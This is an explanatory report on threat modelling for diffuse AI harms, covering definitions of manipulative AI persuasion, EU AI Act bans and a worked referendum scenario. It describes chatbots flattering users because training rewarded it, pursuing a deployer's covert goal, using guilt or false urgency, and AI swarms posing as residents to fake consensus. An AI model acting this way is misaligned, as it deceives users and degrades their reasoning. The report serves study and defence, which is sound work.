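# Threat models for societal-scale AI harms: manipulation and the loss of societal resilience

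## What is a threat model, and why do societal harms fit it badly?

A threat model is a structured account of how a harm could happen. It covers who or what would cause the harm, with what capability and by which steps, as well as who would be harmed and how badly. Computer security engineers developed the practice in the 1990s to find weaknesses in software before attackers did. AI companies and governments now use it to decide which dangers to test a new model for and which safeguards to build.

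The best-developed AI threat models concern events, such as a cyberattack on a power grid or the release of a pathogen. Other harms that people fear from AI are diffuse, meaning that they are spread over many people and a long time, with no single event that marks them. A popular chatbot might slightly shift the political beliefs of millions of people. Workers and pupils might stop checking what a machine tells them. A newspaper might lose its readers' trust over ten years, partly because of AI and partly for older reasons. Analysts can write threat models for diffuse harms, but several parts of those models are hard to fill in.

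### Where the practice comes from

In *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling*, the security engineer Adam Shostack names the attack trees in Edward Amoroso's 1994 textbook as one of the better-known early attempts at threat modelling. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at its root, and each branch is a way of reaching it. In 1999 Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg of Microsoft added STRIDE, a checklist whose letters stand for six kinds of attack: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying what one did), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). In *Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues explain that the idea is to work out how an intruder might attack, then build in defences while designing and writing new or updated software.

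Practitioners have since reduced the work to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the result was good enough. The questions, which appear in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, are general, but the habits around them come from securing a bounded system against an intruder. Even the word "threat" can suggest an intruder. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* defines it as an action that can cause harm, and adds that some security specialists also use it for the person who acts.

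AI developers inherited both senses. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines threat modelling as identifying how "threat actors" could use frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) to produce catastrophic outcomes. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025), a set of commitments that AI developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, uses the term "risk modelling" instead, because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. It defines risk modelling more widely, as specifying the pathways through which a risk from a model might materialise, which doesn't require an attacker. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but an analyst who starts from actors will miss harms that one who starts from pathways can at least describe.

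### The parts of an AI threat model

A full threat model for an AI system has eight parts:

- the source: an outside attacker, the developer, an ordinary user, or the model itself behaving in a way nobody asked for
- the capability: what the model must be able to do
- access: how the source gets to use that capability, whether through a chat window, a programming interface or a downloaded copy
- the pathway: the chain of steps that leads from the AI system to the harm
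- the target: the people, systems or institutions at the end of the chain
- the harm itself
- the scale: how many people it reaches, how badly and for how long
- the baseline: how much of this would happen without the model

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call for realistic descriptions of the most plausible pathways to severe harm and the damage to expect from each. A developer can use such a description to work out which capability to measure in the laboratory as a stand-in for real-world danger.

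Source and access belong together because different actors can do different things with the same model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses a matrix of six attributes to describe adversaries, and grades them by what they can do with a model. A "basic" actor writes prompts through an existing interface. An "advanced" actor connects the model to outside tools and runs long automated workflows. The most capable actors alter the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or draw out capabilities that the field had not thought achievable.

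Authors most often skip the baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) builds its analysis around marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what would happen without it. The paper is about open models, whose weights anyone can download, but the reasoning applies to any model. An analyst first names the threat and the likely actors, then describes the existing risk and defences. Next, the analyst looks for evidence of added risk, judges how easily new defences could counter it, and states the assumptions. The result also depends on the comparison, because a model may add a good deal of risk compared with a web search but very little compared with a rival model already on sale.

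Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The disinformation study identified the threat but did not cover existing defences or give evidence of marginal risk. They point out that an incomplete study can still be correct. However, it cannot show by itself that the model made things worse.

### Two threats that fit

In a biological threat model, for example, the source is a small group with some scientific training but without the expertise it needs. The capability is expert-level help with laboratory problems, which the group gets through a chat service or a downloaded model. The pathway runs from the first idea to a release. The target is a population, the harm is illness and death, and epidemiologists can estimate the scale. For the baseline, researchers can give one set of volunteers a model and another set only the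 internet, and compare how far each gets. This comparison gives an answer, though it goes out of date as models improve.

Cyber threats work much the same way. *Our Research Agenda*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes how the institute and its security partners pick out scenarios that could do significant harm, define the capabilities a model would need for them, and ask how much expertise a person would need to get those capabilities out of the model. They had built more than 80 automated tests on this basis when the agenda was published, and they planned studies comparing less skilled people with and without AI help. The rest of the threat model is easy to fill in. The target could be a hospital network, the harm a shutdown, and the scale could be measured in lost money and delayed operations.

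Threat modelling is useful in both cases because the pathway has stages that an attacker cannot skip. The developer's framework quoted above relies on this. Its staff test whether a model "uniquely enables" one essential part of a scenario, and do not try to reproduce the whole. If the model cannot supply a part the attacker lacks, the attack fails at that stage.

These cases are not easy. Kapoor and colleagues note that software tools for finding security flaws serve defenders as well as attackers, so a developer who sees a customer searching for flaws cannot be sure whether the customer is a defender or an attacker. But once an attack has happened, everyone can at least agree that it was an attack.

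### Two that do not

We can fill in the same form for mass manipulation. Manipulation here means persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason. The source could be a foreign state, a domestic campaign, an advertiser, the developer of a popular chatbot, or a model that has picked up a slant in training. The capability is fluent, well-aimed conversation, which is also what paying customers want. The access required is an ordinary account. The pathway runs from messages to beliefs, then to actions such as voting or staying at home, and then to some public result.

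Manipulation can change enough votes to decide a close election and still be too small for an ordinary poll to detect. Suppose that messages reach ten million voters and change the vote of one in 500. That moves 20,000 votes, a shift of 0.2 percentage points. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, and a pollster would need roughly 240,000 respondents to bring it down to 0.2. Even that poll would show only that opinion had moved, not why, because parties, newspapers and relatives would also have been trying to influence voters.

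The weakening of an institution is even harder to fit into a threat model. Suppose a planning office must answer every objection from residents. Residents start writing their objections with a chatbot, the number triples, and officials who are short of time use another model to summarise them. After some years nobody reads an objection in full, residents suspect this, and fewer of them accept the office's decisions. Everyone involved contributed to the harm, so it has no single source, and the capability involved is only writing a decent letter. Some would call the residents' use of chatbots a gain for democracy, since people who could never have written such a letter now can. The baseline is also in doubt, because the office was probably short of staff before chatbots.

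| Part of the threat model | Biological or cyber threat | Mass manipulation or a weakened institution |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An attacker with a goal | Sometimes no attacker, only people and firms acting for ordinary reasons |
| Capability and access | A rare skill that a developer can test for and restrict | Common skills; lawful acts resemble harmful ones |
| Pathway | Stages an attacker cannot skip | People notice, adapt and change the later steps |
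| Harm | Deaths, outages, stolen money | Disputed, often along political lines |
| Scale | A count of losses from one attack | Many small effects, each too small to detect |
| Baseline | A comparison with and without the model | No single event to separate before from after |

Some of these difficulties are worse than others. Every field with dual-use tools has to deal with lawful acts that look like harmful ones. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) notes that legitimate and illegitimate use may differ only in degree: a content filter can bury fake news or steer public opinion. Attackers and defenders in computer security constantly adapt to each other, but with manipulation the adaptation can itself do damage. Readers who learn that any video may be fake can start to doubt the real ones, and Brundage and colleagues expected authoritarian governments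 to benefit from this doubt.

The lack of a distinct event causes the biggest practical problem, because much of safety regulation is built around incidents. A developer that has signed the *Code of Practice* must report serious incidents with start and end dates (which can be approximate), the victims or affected group, the chain of events, and an analysis of the model outputs that contributed. Such a report can describe a chatbot's part in one person's death, but it can't describe a slow decline in a country's trust in its courts in a way that an official could act on. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which splits a risk pathway into a source, intermediate steps and a final harm, similarly distinguishes direct harms, which may need an immediate response, from systemic ones, which can be harder to detect and address.

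One remedy is to be more specific. The Code lists harmful manipulation among its risks, but EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), from a network of organisations that support democracy, objects that the wording is too abstract to act on. EPD wants the Code to name concrete threats, such as synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting and fabricated content about an election. That would help, and a developer could test for both, but both examples have an attacker, an act and a date. Being specific in this way improves the threat model for harms that already resembled security problems, but it doesn't help with the case of the planning office.

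### Misuse, accident and structure

The report by Brundage and colleagues, which came out of a 2017 workshop at Oxford, was an early attempt to treat political threats from AI as security threats. Alongside digital and physical security, it covered threats to "political security", including surveillance of whole populations, targeted propaganda and doctored video. It considered only cases in which a person or organisation sets out to undermine someone else's security. It left out indirect effects, such as mass unemployment, and dangers that grow from the interaction of people who mean no harm, though it called such threats "real, important, and urgent".

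A year later, Allan Dafoe, one of the report's authors, took up what it had set aside. AI risks are usually divided into misuse, where a person uses the technology unethically, and accident, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both categories tend to focus attention on the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, and how that situation in turn shapes the technology.

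"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" uses the railway as a historical example. On one reading of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced European governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped bring on a war that many of them saw as defensive. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. If that reading is right, the railways made war more likely even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them. The article compares such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope grew so steep than what set it off.

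What looks like a plain accident can also have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

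If changing the behaviour of one person or one system would remove most of a risk, misuse or accident describes it well enough. If the risk would stay about the same, the cause is structural. Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, kept this test in 2025 when they sorted AI risks into misuse, misalignment (the model knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes and structural risks. They put structural risks outside the scope of their work because, they wrote, each tends to need its own approach, and often new norms or institutions that an AI developer is badly placed to create. That is a fair reason, but it leaves the harms with no attacker for others to address.

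*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that the categories overlap and that a "structural" category would have vague boundaries. In a discussion under the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper, remarked that "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. That implication is troubling in the Uber case, where particular engineers turned off a brake. It seems safer to ask how each of the three categories applies to a threat model than to assign each harm to only one. For example, mass manipulation is misuse when a state runs a covert campaign, but it can be structural when rival firms each tune their chatbots to please users and none could stop without losing customers.

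### Resilience

When there is no attacker to stop, much depends on societal resilience, the ability of a society's people and institutions to withstand a shock or strain, adapt to it and recover. Kapoor and colleagues give a technical example of its absence in the Meltdown and Spectre attacks, which put a large part of the world's computers at risk at once because so many depended on processors of similar design. They suggest that many applications built on one AI model could fail together in the same way.

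In threat models for biology and computing, resilience is mostly a defence. Shah and colleagues propose using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly, so that an attacker who obtains a dangerous capability can do less with it. For diffuse harms, resilience is both a defence and one of the things at risk. Independent newsrooms, for example, help the public see through influence operations (organised, usually covert campaigns to change opinion or behaviour), but AI may also weaken those newsrooms. Such damage makes the next shock worse, so a threat model that covers only the immediate harm will understate the damage. Timing is also a problem, because AI capabilities can advance in months while regulation, insurance and infrastructure take years to respond, as Anthropic (2026) points out in the research agenda of its Anthropic Institute.

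### Who does the work

AISI has one team for human influence and another for societal resilience. According to AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, the resilience team uses threat modelling among other methods and began with overreliance on AI in critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and financial instability. Google DeepMind models misuse through its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for testing models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team studies how its Claude models affect the way people think, work and relate to one another, according to the team's *Societal Impacts* page. OpenAI keeps a threat model for each category of severe risk it tracks and requires a plausible causal pathway to harm, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The EU AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, issued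 a tender worth about €9 million that includes risk-modelling workshops on harmful manipulation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Academic groups, including the Princeton and Stanford researchers around Kapoor and Bommasani, supply methods and check whether other people's threat models are sound.

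## When does AI persuasion count as harmful manipulation?

Analysts writing a threat model for manipulation must first decide which attempts to influence people belong in it. Doctors, teachers, campaigners and salespeople all try to change what others believe or do, and people often want them to. Some people hire a coach to help them lose weight or learn a skill. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats manipulation and rational persuasion as two forms of persuasion, and Google DeepMind's later tests build on its definition.

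### One conversation, five kinds of influence

On this definition, rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An AI output is manipulative if it meets three conditions. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information. It is also likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making. An output can be manipulative even if it doesn't succeed in influencing anyone and nobody intended it to manipulate.

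Suppose a property company runs a chatbot for its tenants. The company owns land along the route of a proposed tram line, and a tenant asks the chatbot whether to sign a petition for the tram. The chatbot could try to get his signature in several ways:

- Rational persuasion: it tells him that, according to the city's published study, the tram would cut his trip to the hospital from 50 minutes to 30.
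- Manipulation without a lie: it asks how he could look his elderly neighbours in the eye if he didn't sign.
- Deception: it tells him that the council has ruled out better buses, which is false.
- Coercion: it tells him that the company won't renew his lease unless he signs.
- Nudging: it shows him a form on which the "sign" box is already ticked, though he can untick it.

El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as manipulation that plants a false belief. Coercion is separate because it openly leaves the person only one sensible choice. Nudging is harder to classify. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish it from manipulation because it changes how choices are arranged. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, think some nudges are manipulative, depending on whether the nudge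 is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or corrects one. They approve of nutrition labels but find it plausibly manipulative to put healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria, though they add that this may still be justified.

Real conversations mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the line between the two is "hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence about exercise while shaming the client's body. It is therefore better for testers to judge single replies than whole conversations.

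### Process harm and outcome harm

If the tenant doesn't sign despite the guilt appeal, the chatbot has still treated him badly. El-Sayed and colleagues call this process harm, the wrong done by the manipulative method itself. Outcome harm is the damage that follows when a changed belief or action hurts the person or others. On their account, rational persuasion does no process harm but can cause outcome harm. For example, a sound argument for eating better could lead someone toward an eating disorder.

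They focused on process harm partly because outcomes vary so much from person to person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Outcomes also have many causes, and company policies already forbid the most obviously bad ones, such as encouraging self-harm. The focus on process also suits diffuse harms, because a developer can inspect a model's replies before release, whereas the effect on a country's politics might take years to appear.

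El-Sayed and colleagues also argue that people agree more about whether manipulation is wrong than about which outcomes are harmful. But few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong on balance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018); an interrogator might rightly use it to find a hidden bomb. The entry also discusses Shlomo Cohen, who denies that manipulation is even typically bad, since people use mild forms of it to smooth over awkwardness. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be fully autonomous while being manipulated, so any loss of autonomy needs separate evidence. If that is right, a count of manipulative replies measures how often a model does something suspect, but is a weaker measure of how much anyone's autonomy has suffered.

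Outcomes alone also can't determine whether persuasion is harmful manipulation. Most people think a manipulator can wrong someone even while benefiting them, which is why showing that well-meant nudges work doesn't end the argument over them.

### The techniques

The 2024 taxonomy sorts persuasive mechanisms into six groups and ranks them by their risk of process harm. Deception and "manipulative strategies", including fearmongering and gaslighting (making people doubt their own sense of reality), rank highest. Building trust and rapport, seeming human, and altering how choices appear rank in the middle. Personalisation ranks lowest because fitting a sound argument to its listener does no harm in itself, although personalisation can make a fear appeal more effective. El-Sayed and colleagues say the ranking is inexact, and they use it to decide which countermeasures to develop first.

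For their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues consulted outside experts and chose eight "cues" to look for in a model's replies. In the tenant's conversation, they might look like this:

- an appeal to guilt: he will be letting his neighbours down
- an appeal to fear: without the tram, the district will fall into ruin
- maligning others: the tram's opponents despise people who can't afford a car
- doubt about his surroundings: he can't trust anything the newspapers or the council tell him
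- doubt about his own perception: he is probably misremembering how good the buses are
- a false promise: his rent will fall once the tram is running
- social pressure: everyone else in the building has signed
- false urgency: he must decide tonight, when the petition stays open for a month

A list like this is much easier to apply than a definition, but its eight cues leave out much of the taxonomy, including flattery and cherry-picking. An invented statistic about tram costs wouldn't fit any of the cues well either.

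### Three philosophical accounts

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making, in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Definitions in AI research still commonly include covertness, as in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026). But some manipulation is in plain view. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) gives the examples of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, which buyers may see through, and a website that makes cancelling a subscription exhausting. Klenk also worries that defining manipulation as hidden makes it easy to respond by telling victims to be more alert, when it would be fairer to regulate the people doing it.

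In 1996, Robert Noggle described manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them, for example by producing a false belief or more guilt than the situation deserves. In his 2025 version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, manipulation works by inducing a mistake. This also covers pressure, as when someone gives in to nagging against their better judgement.

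An account of this type is hard to apply to AI because there may be no manipulator. Klenk gives the example of a website owner who lets software try out several designs and keep whichever sells most. The winning design may trick customers even though nobody intended it to. Klenk therefore proposes a test of indifference: an influence is manipulative if it is directed at being effective and the aim of showing people reasons doesn't explain the choice of method. This test can apply to a machine because a tester can ask what function a message serves. Klenk suggests comparing what the system wrote with what it would have written if it had been trying to show the user reasons.

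Klenk acknowledges two difficulties with the test. It could class every generative AI system as manipulative, and the purpose of a message is rarely clear from its wording. For example, "you promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair complaint.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the chatbot gives the tenant five true points in favour of the tram and leaves out the tax rise that would pay for it. Susser and colleagues would have little objection if it were openly a campaign's chatbot, but a tenant who takes it for a neutral helper can't easily see what is missing. For Noggle, the answer depends on whether someone meant the tenant to overlook a relevant cost. Klenk would ask whether the five points were given to inform him or to get his signature. The 2024 definition supports both answers, because relevant facts are characteristic of rational persuasion, but the taxonomy includes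 cherry-picking.

Next, the tenant shows the chatbot his muddled letter to the council, and it calls the letter superb. If he recognises this as flattery, the influence isn't hidden. He may now hold a false belief about his letter, which is the type of fault Noggle has in mind, but a chatbot that learned to flatter in training may have intended nothing. Klenk's account handles this case best, because if training rewarded whatever users liked, the praise has nothing to do with the letter's quality.

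In the third and most awkward case, the chatbot doesn't disclose that the company has told it to win signatures, but everything it tells the tenant is accurate and reasonably complete. He is wrong about the chatbot's purpose but not about the tram. Susser and colleagues require an exploited weakness as well as concealment, so this would be manipulation only if his trust in a helpful assistant counted as a weakness. Even by Klenk's comparison, it might not be manipulation if an honest adviser would have given the same facts.

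Google DeepMind's two papers also seem to treat this case differently. Under the 2024 definition, it looks like rational persuasion. Under the 2026 definition, it isn't rational persuasion, because that requires transparent goals. But it may not count as manipulation either, because the 2026 paper describes manipulation as deliberately bypassing a person's capacity to reason, and accurate facts don't obviously do that. One condition of the 2026 experiments resembled this case, in that the model had a covert goal and instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

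### What EU law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, whose prohibitions have applied since February 2025, bans manipulative techniques only when other conditions are also met. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists conditions that must all hold: someone markets or uses an AI system; the system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques; these have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour; and they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The distortion must also impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made. A second ban, with the same harm condition, covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

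The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the ban can apply even where nobody intended to manipulate, despite the word "purposefully". That makes the ban easier to apply to chatbots than Noggle's account, but the harm condition is still the main obstacle. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's summary, lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and says regulators should consider severity, cumulative effects, scale, the vulnerability of those affected, and whether the harm is reversible. A lawyer could use "cumulative effects" and "scale" to argue that small harms to many people add up.

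It would be hard to argue that the AI Act prohibits a chatbot that talks tenants into signing a petition. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* calls for a narrow reading of the prohibitions, because the fines run to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines don't bind the courts, as the Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), makes clear. Still, the case would be much easier to make against a chatbot that talked tenants out of their savings.

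Testers have reasons to set a lower threshold. Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. But they point out that researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to volunteers, and they also want to catch small individual harms that could add up.

### The same thousand conversations

Suppose 1,000 tenants ask the chatbot about the petition. It makes a guilt appeal to 100 of them, gives 300 others true points in favour but hides the tax rise, and gives the remaining 600 a balanced answer. Compared with similar tenants who never used the chatbot, 120 more people sign: 20 after a guilt appeal, 60 after a one-sided answer and 40 after a balanced one.

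| Basis of the test | What the tester counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight cues | Replies that contain a listed technique | 100 |
| Full 2024 taxonomy | The same, plus cherry-picking | Up to 400 |
| Hidden influence | Influence that tenants couldn't easily notice | About 300, plus any guilt appeals that went unnoticed |
| Induced mistakes | Attempts to make tenants reason badly | 100, or 400 if someone meant them to overlook the tax |
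| Indifference to reasons | Replies chosen because they win signatures | 400, if that is how the company tuned the chatbot |
| Changed behaviour | Extra signatures, whatever the method | 120 |
| Article 5 | Significant harm, actual or likely | Probably 0 |

So a company could truthfully report a manipulation rate of 10% or 40% for the same chatbot. The figure of 120 would overstate manipulation, because it includes 40 people who simply learned something and made up their minds. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate the effect of manipulation from that of ordinary persuasion.

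### Is the definition too narrow?

Critics of a narrow definition can point to the one-sided answers, which won three times as many signatures as the guilt appeals in this invented example. In real experiments that Akbulut and colleagues summarise, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chatbot's persuasiveness depended mainly on how much factual material it offered, and Lin and colleagues found that chatbots moved voters in three countries by presenting relevant facts and evidence. These findings suggest that the most effective way to influence people at scale may be to present facts, which the definition treats as benign. An assistant that answered a whole city's questions about the tram could change the result without a single guilt appeal or false statement, if its owner chose which facts people heard. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that rational persuasion can cause outcome harm. The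 2026 paper does not address that debate.

The usual objection to a wider definition is that it would cover much of ordinary life. A doctor who wants a patient to take her tablets picks the facts most likely to persuade her. Graphic warnings about smoking often give smokers no new information and work on their feelings, yet few people would call them manipulative. Klenk makes a similar complaint about *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), an early paper whose definition of manipulation by language models combined bypassed reasoning, trickery and pressure. Klenk argues that such a broad definition would give designers too many requirements and make them lose sight of what manipulation is. A model trained on it might refuse to draft a campaign leaflet or urge a smoker to quit. EU guidance also allows some influence of this kind. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines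 on Prohibited AI Practices*, a prohibited distortion of behaviour must go beyond "lawful persuasion".

Counting only outcomes would be worse, because the tester would have to decide which changes of mind were bad. That would mean taking a side on whether the city should build a tram, which is the question its residents are debating.

The reply is persuasive about the word "manipulation", but it doesn't make the city-wide assistant less worrying. It seems better to keep the definition narrow and treat large-scale persuasion as a separate threat. Testers would measure how much a model can influence people by any method, and record who set its goal and whether users know that goal. This would flag the property company's chatbot but not the doctor, because her patient knows what she wants and why. It would still miss an openly partisan assistant used by most of a country.

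## How is a threat model for a diffuse harm built?

To build a threat model for a diffuse harm, analysts choose the harm, write scenarios, break each one into steps and look for evidence on every step. They then rate likelihood and severity, choose indicators to watch, and revise the model as the indicators or the technology change.

Suppose a small country will vote next year on whether to end a gas contract with a neighbouring state. The neighbour wants to keep the contract. Analysts at a government institute worry that the neighbour will run a covert campaign using chatbots that pose as local residents. They have to decide whether to build a threat model for this and what to put in it.

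### Choosing the harm

AISI's Societal Resilience team looks for risks that current or near-term frontier systems make possible and that could cause serious harm. It also has to believe that it can feasibly track, monitor and mitigate them. These criteria led it to the four areas it began with:

- critical overreliance: people who run energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications come to depend on AI for critical decisions, which could end in accidents or widespread failures
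- emotional dependence: AI companions and other human-like systems leave users, especially young and vulnerable ones, attached to them and open to manipulation
- fraud and crime: criminals use AI to run more convincing scams, faster and on a larger scale
- financial instability: AI agents make interconnected decisions in markets, which could lead to crashes or a shortage of ready money

The team also wants to monitor a longer list, which includes AI's effects on the labour market and on the "information ecosystem". The referendum campaign would probably go on that list, because it is near-term and serious but hard to track.

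One objection is that these criteria favour harms that are easy to measure. Banks count fraud losses, exchanges record every price and grid operators log every outage, but nobody records how often citizens accept a court ruling they dislike. A team that models only the harms it can track may end up with good models of less important ones. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* instead puts breadth before precision, on the grounds that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

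AISI's approach still has much in its favor. A government team has to give ministers something they can act on, and people easily mistake a threat model that nobody can check for knowledge. The team also didn't apply the criterion very strictly, since it included emotional dependence, which leaves no record comparable to fraud losses. It plans to develop new data collection methods and risk indicators, which may make hard-to-track harms easier to track. But the objection seems right about the order of work. Analysts can rate a harm's seriousness first and note separately how well they could track it. If a harm is serious and nobody can track it, that is a reason to fund better measurement.

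Analysts also need a way to find harms that nobody has data on yet. In the probabilistic framework, they list an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its means of acting on the world, and the parts of society it could affect. They then take one item at a time, hold the rest fixed, and ask what would become possible if that item reached its highest plausible level. For a society's shared knowledge, they ask how much damage today's chatbots could do if the public got worse at telling true from false. An analyst could arrive at the referendum campaign this way without assuming that models improve.

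### Writing the scenarios

A scenario can be described simply as a hazard, an event and a consequence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies this format to biological weapons. The hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. In the referendum case, the hazard is a model that can keep up a convincing conversation for months, and the consequence is that voters decide on false grounds. As with other diffuse harms, there is no clear event, because the vote would take place anyway.

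Chin also describes risks along seven dimensions, including whether someone intends the harm, whether one AI agent or several are involved, and whether the path to harm is linear. On these dimensions, biological weapons are intentional, single-agent and linear. The referendum campaign is also intentional, but it involves many agents and its path is nonlinear, because voters who hear about the campaign may stop trusting real neighbours. Chin calls this a second-order effect and notes that the literature often neglects such effects. Chin recommends traditional risk management for linear risks and points to other methods for the rest, such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which is used to find dangerous interactions between parts that may each be working properly.

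The analysts can draw the scenario from *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), which describes groups of cooperating AI agents that imitate human social behaviour, infiltrate communities and fabricate a consensus. Their version might begin ten months before the vote, when a contractor working for the neighbouring state downloads an open-weight model, so that no developer can cut off its access. The contractor sets up several thousand accounts, each with a name, a home town and opinions about football and the state of the roads. The accounts join local groups, make friends, and in the last few weeks start to mention that everyone they know is voting to keep the contract. For the baseline, the analysts assume that without the model the same contractor would run a smaller campaign with 200 paid writers.

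That is only the start of the story, and it could end in at least three ways:

- Changed result: the campaign moves enough votes to save the contract.
- Disputed result: the campaign moves few votes, but journalists expose it and the losing side refuses to accept the outcome.
- False alarm: there is no campaign, but the losing side says there was, and many people believe it.

The false alarm can happen without any chatbots if the public knows such campaigns are possible. An analyst who wrote only the first ending would miss the false alarm, and would probably also judge the whole threat by whether the vote was close.

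### Breaking a scenario into steps

The next stage is pathway modelling, in which the analysts write out the whole chain. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* uses six elements, which they could fill in like this:

1. Source: the model's fluency, its knowledge of local politics and its access to the internet.
2. First hazard: accounts that pass as residents.
3. Intermediate steps: groups accept the accounts, and members come to think that support for the contract is wider than it is.
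4. Propagation: the ways in which the harm spreads or grows between steps, as when members repeat a claim to their families, or many small effects add up.
5. Last hazard: voters choose on the basis of a false picture.
6. Final harm: damage to the country's institutions, in this case its ability to settle a question by voting.

Analysts can build the chain from either end. Working forward, they start with a capability and draw an event tree, which branches wherever things could turn out differently. Working backward, they start with the harm and draw a fault tree of everything that could have caused it. The framework's own example works backward from mass manipulation to its prerequisite, advanced psychological modelling, and then to sophisticated reasoning combined with knowledge of human behaviour. Both directions are worth doing, because analysts who work back from "half the country rejects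 the result" will find the false alarm, which no chain that starts from a chatbot would contain.

Probabilistic risk assessment adds numbers to the chain. Engineers developed it for aerospace and nuclear power, where they use it to find the sequences of events that could damage a reactor core and to estimate how likely each one is. If a harm requires every step in a chain, its probability is the product of the steps:

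P(harm) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Small disagreements about the probability of each step compound when the probabilities are multiplied. If a harm requires five steps, its probability is about 33% when each step is 80% likely and about 8% when each is 60% likely. Nuclear engineers can narrow the range because they know how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable data for a village discussion group.

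Diffuse harms pose other difficulties that better data wouldn't remove. The formula assumes that the harm needs every step, but the referendum campaign could skip several, for instance if a newspaper quoted one of the fake residents. The steps can also change during the campaign as platforms, journalists and voters react. Finally, the last step is a quantity, the number of votes changed. The formula can give the probability that the campaign changes some votes, but predicting how many requires a separate estimate of the campaign's effect.

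### Finding evidence for each step

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* calls for five kinds of input: a description of the system, test results, studies of its internal workings, records from earlier use of comparable systems, and expert opinion. It distinguishes three levels of rigour for the steps that pass through society. A quantitative analysis uses measurements or a validated model, such as a simulation of an economy. A semi-quantitative analysis uses structured expert judgement, backed by historical parallels and social science. A qualitative analysis only sets out what causes what. The framework describes the semi-quantitative level as the most common for societal steps. At every level, analysts must write down their method, evidence and reasoning.

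For the referendum, the analysts' notes might look like this:

| Step | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor runs a capable model unobserved | Tests of models that anyone can download | Goes out of date with each release |
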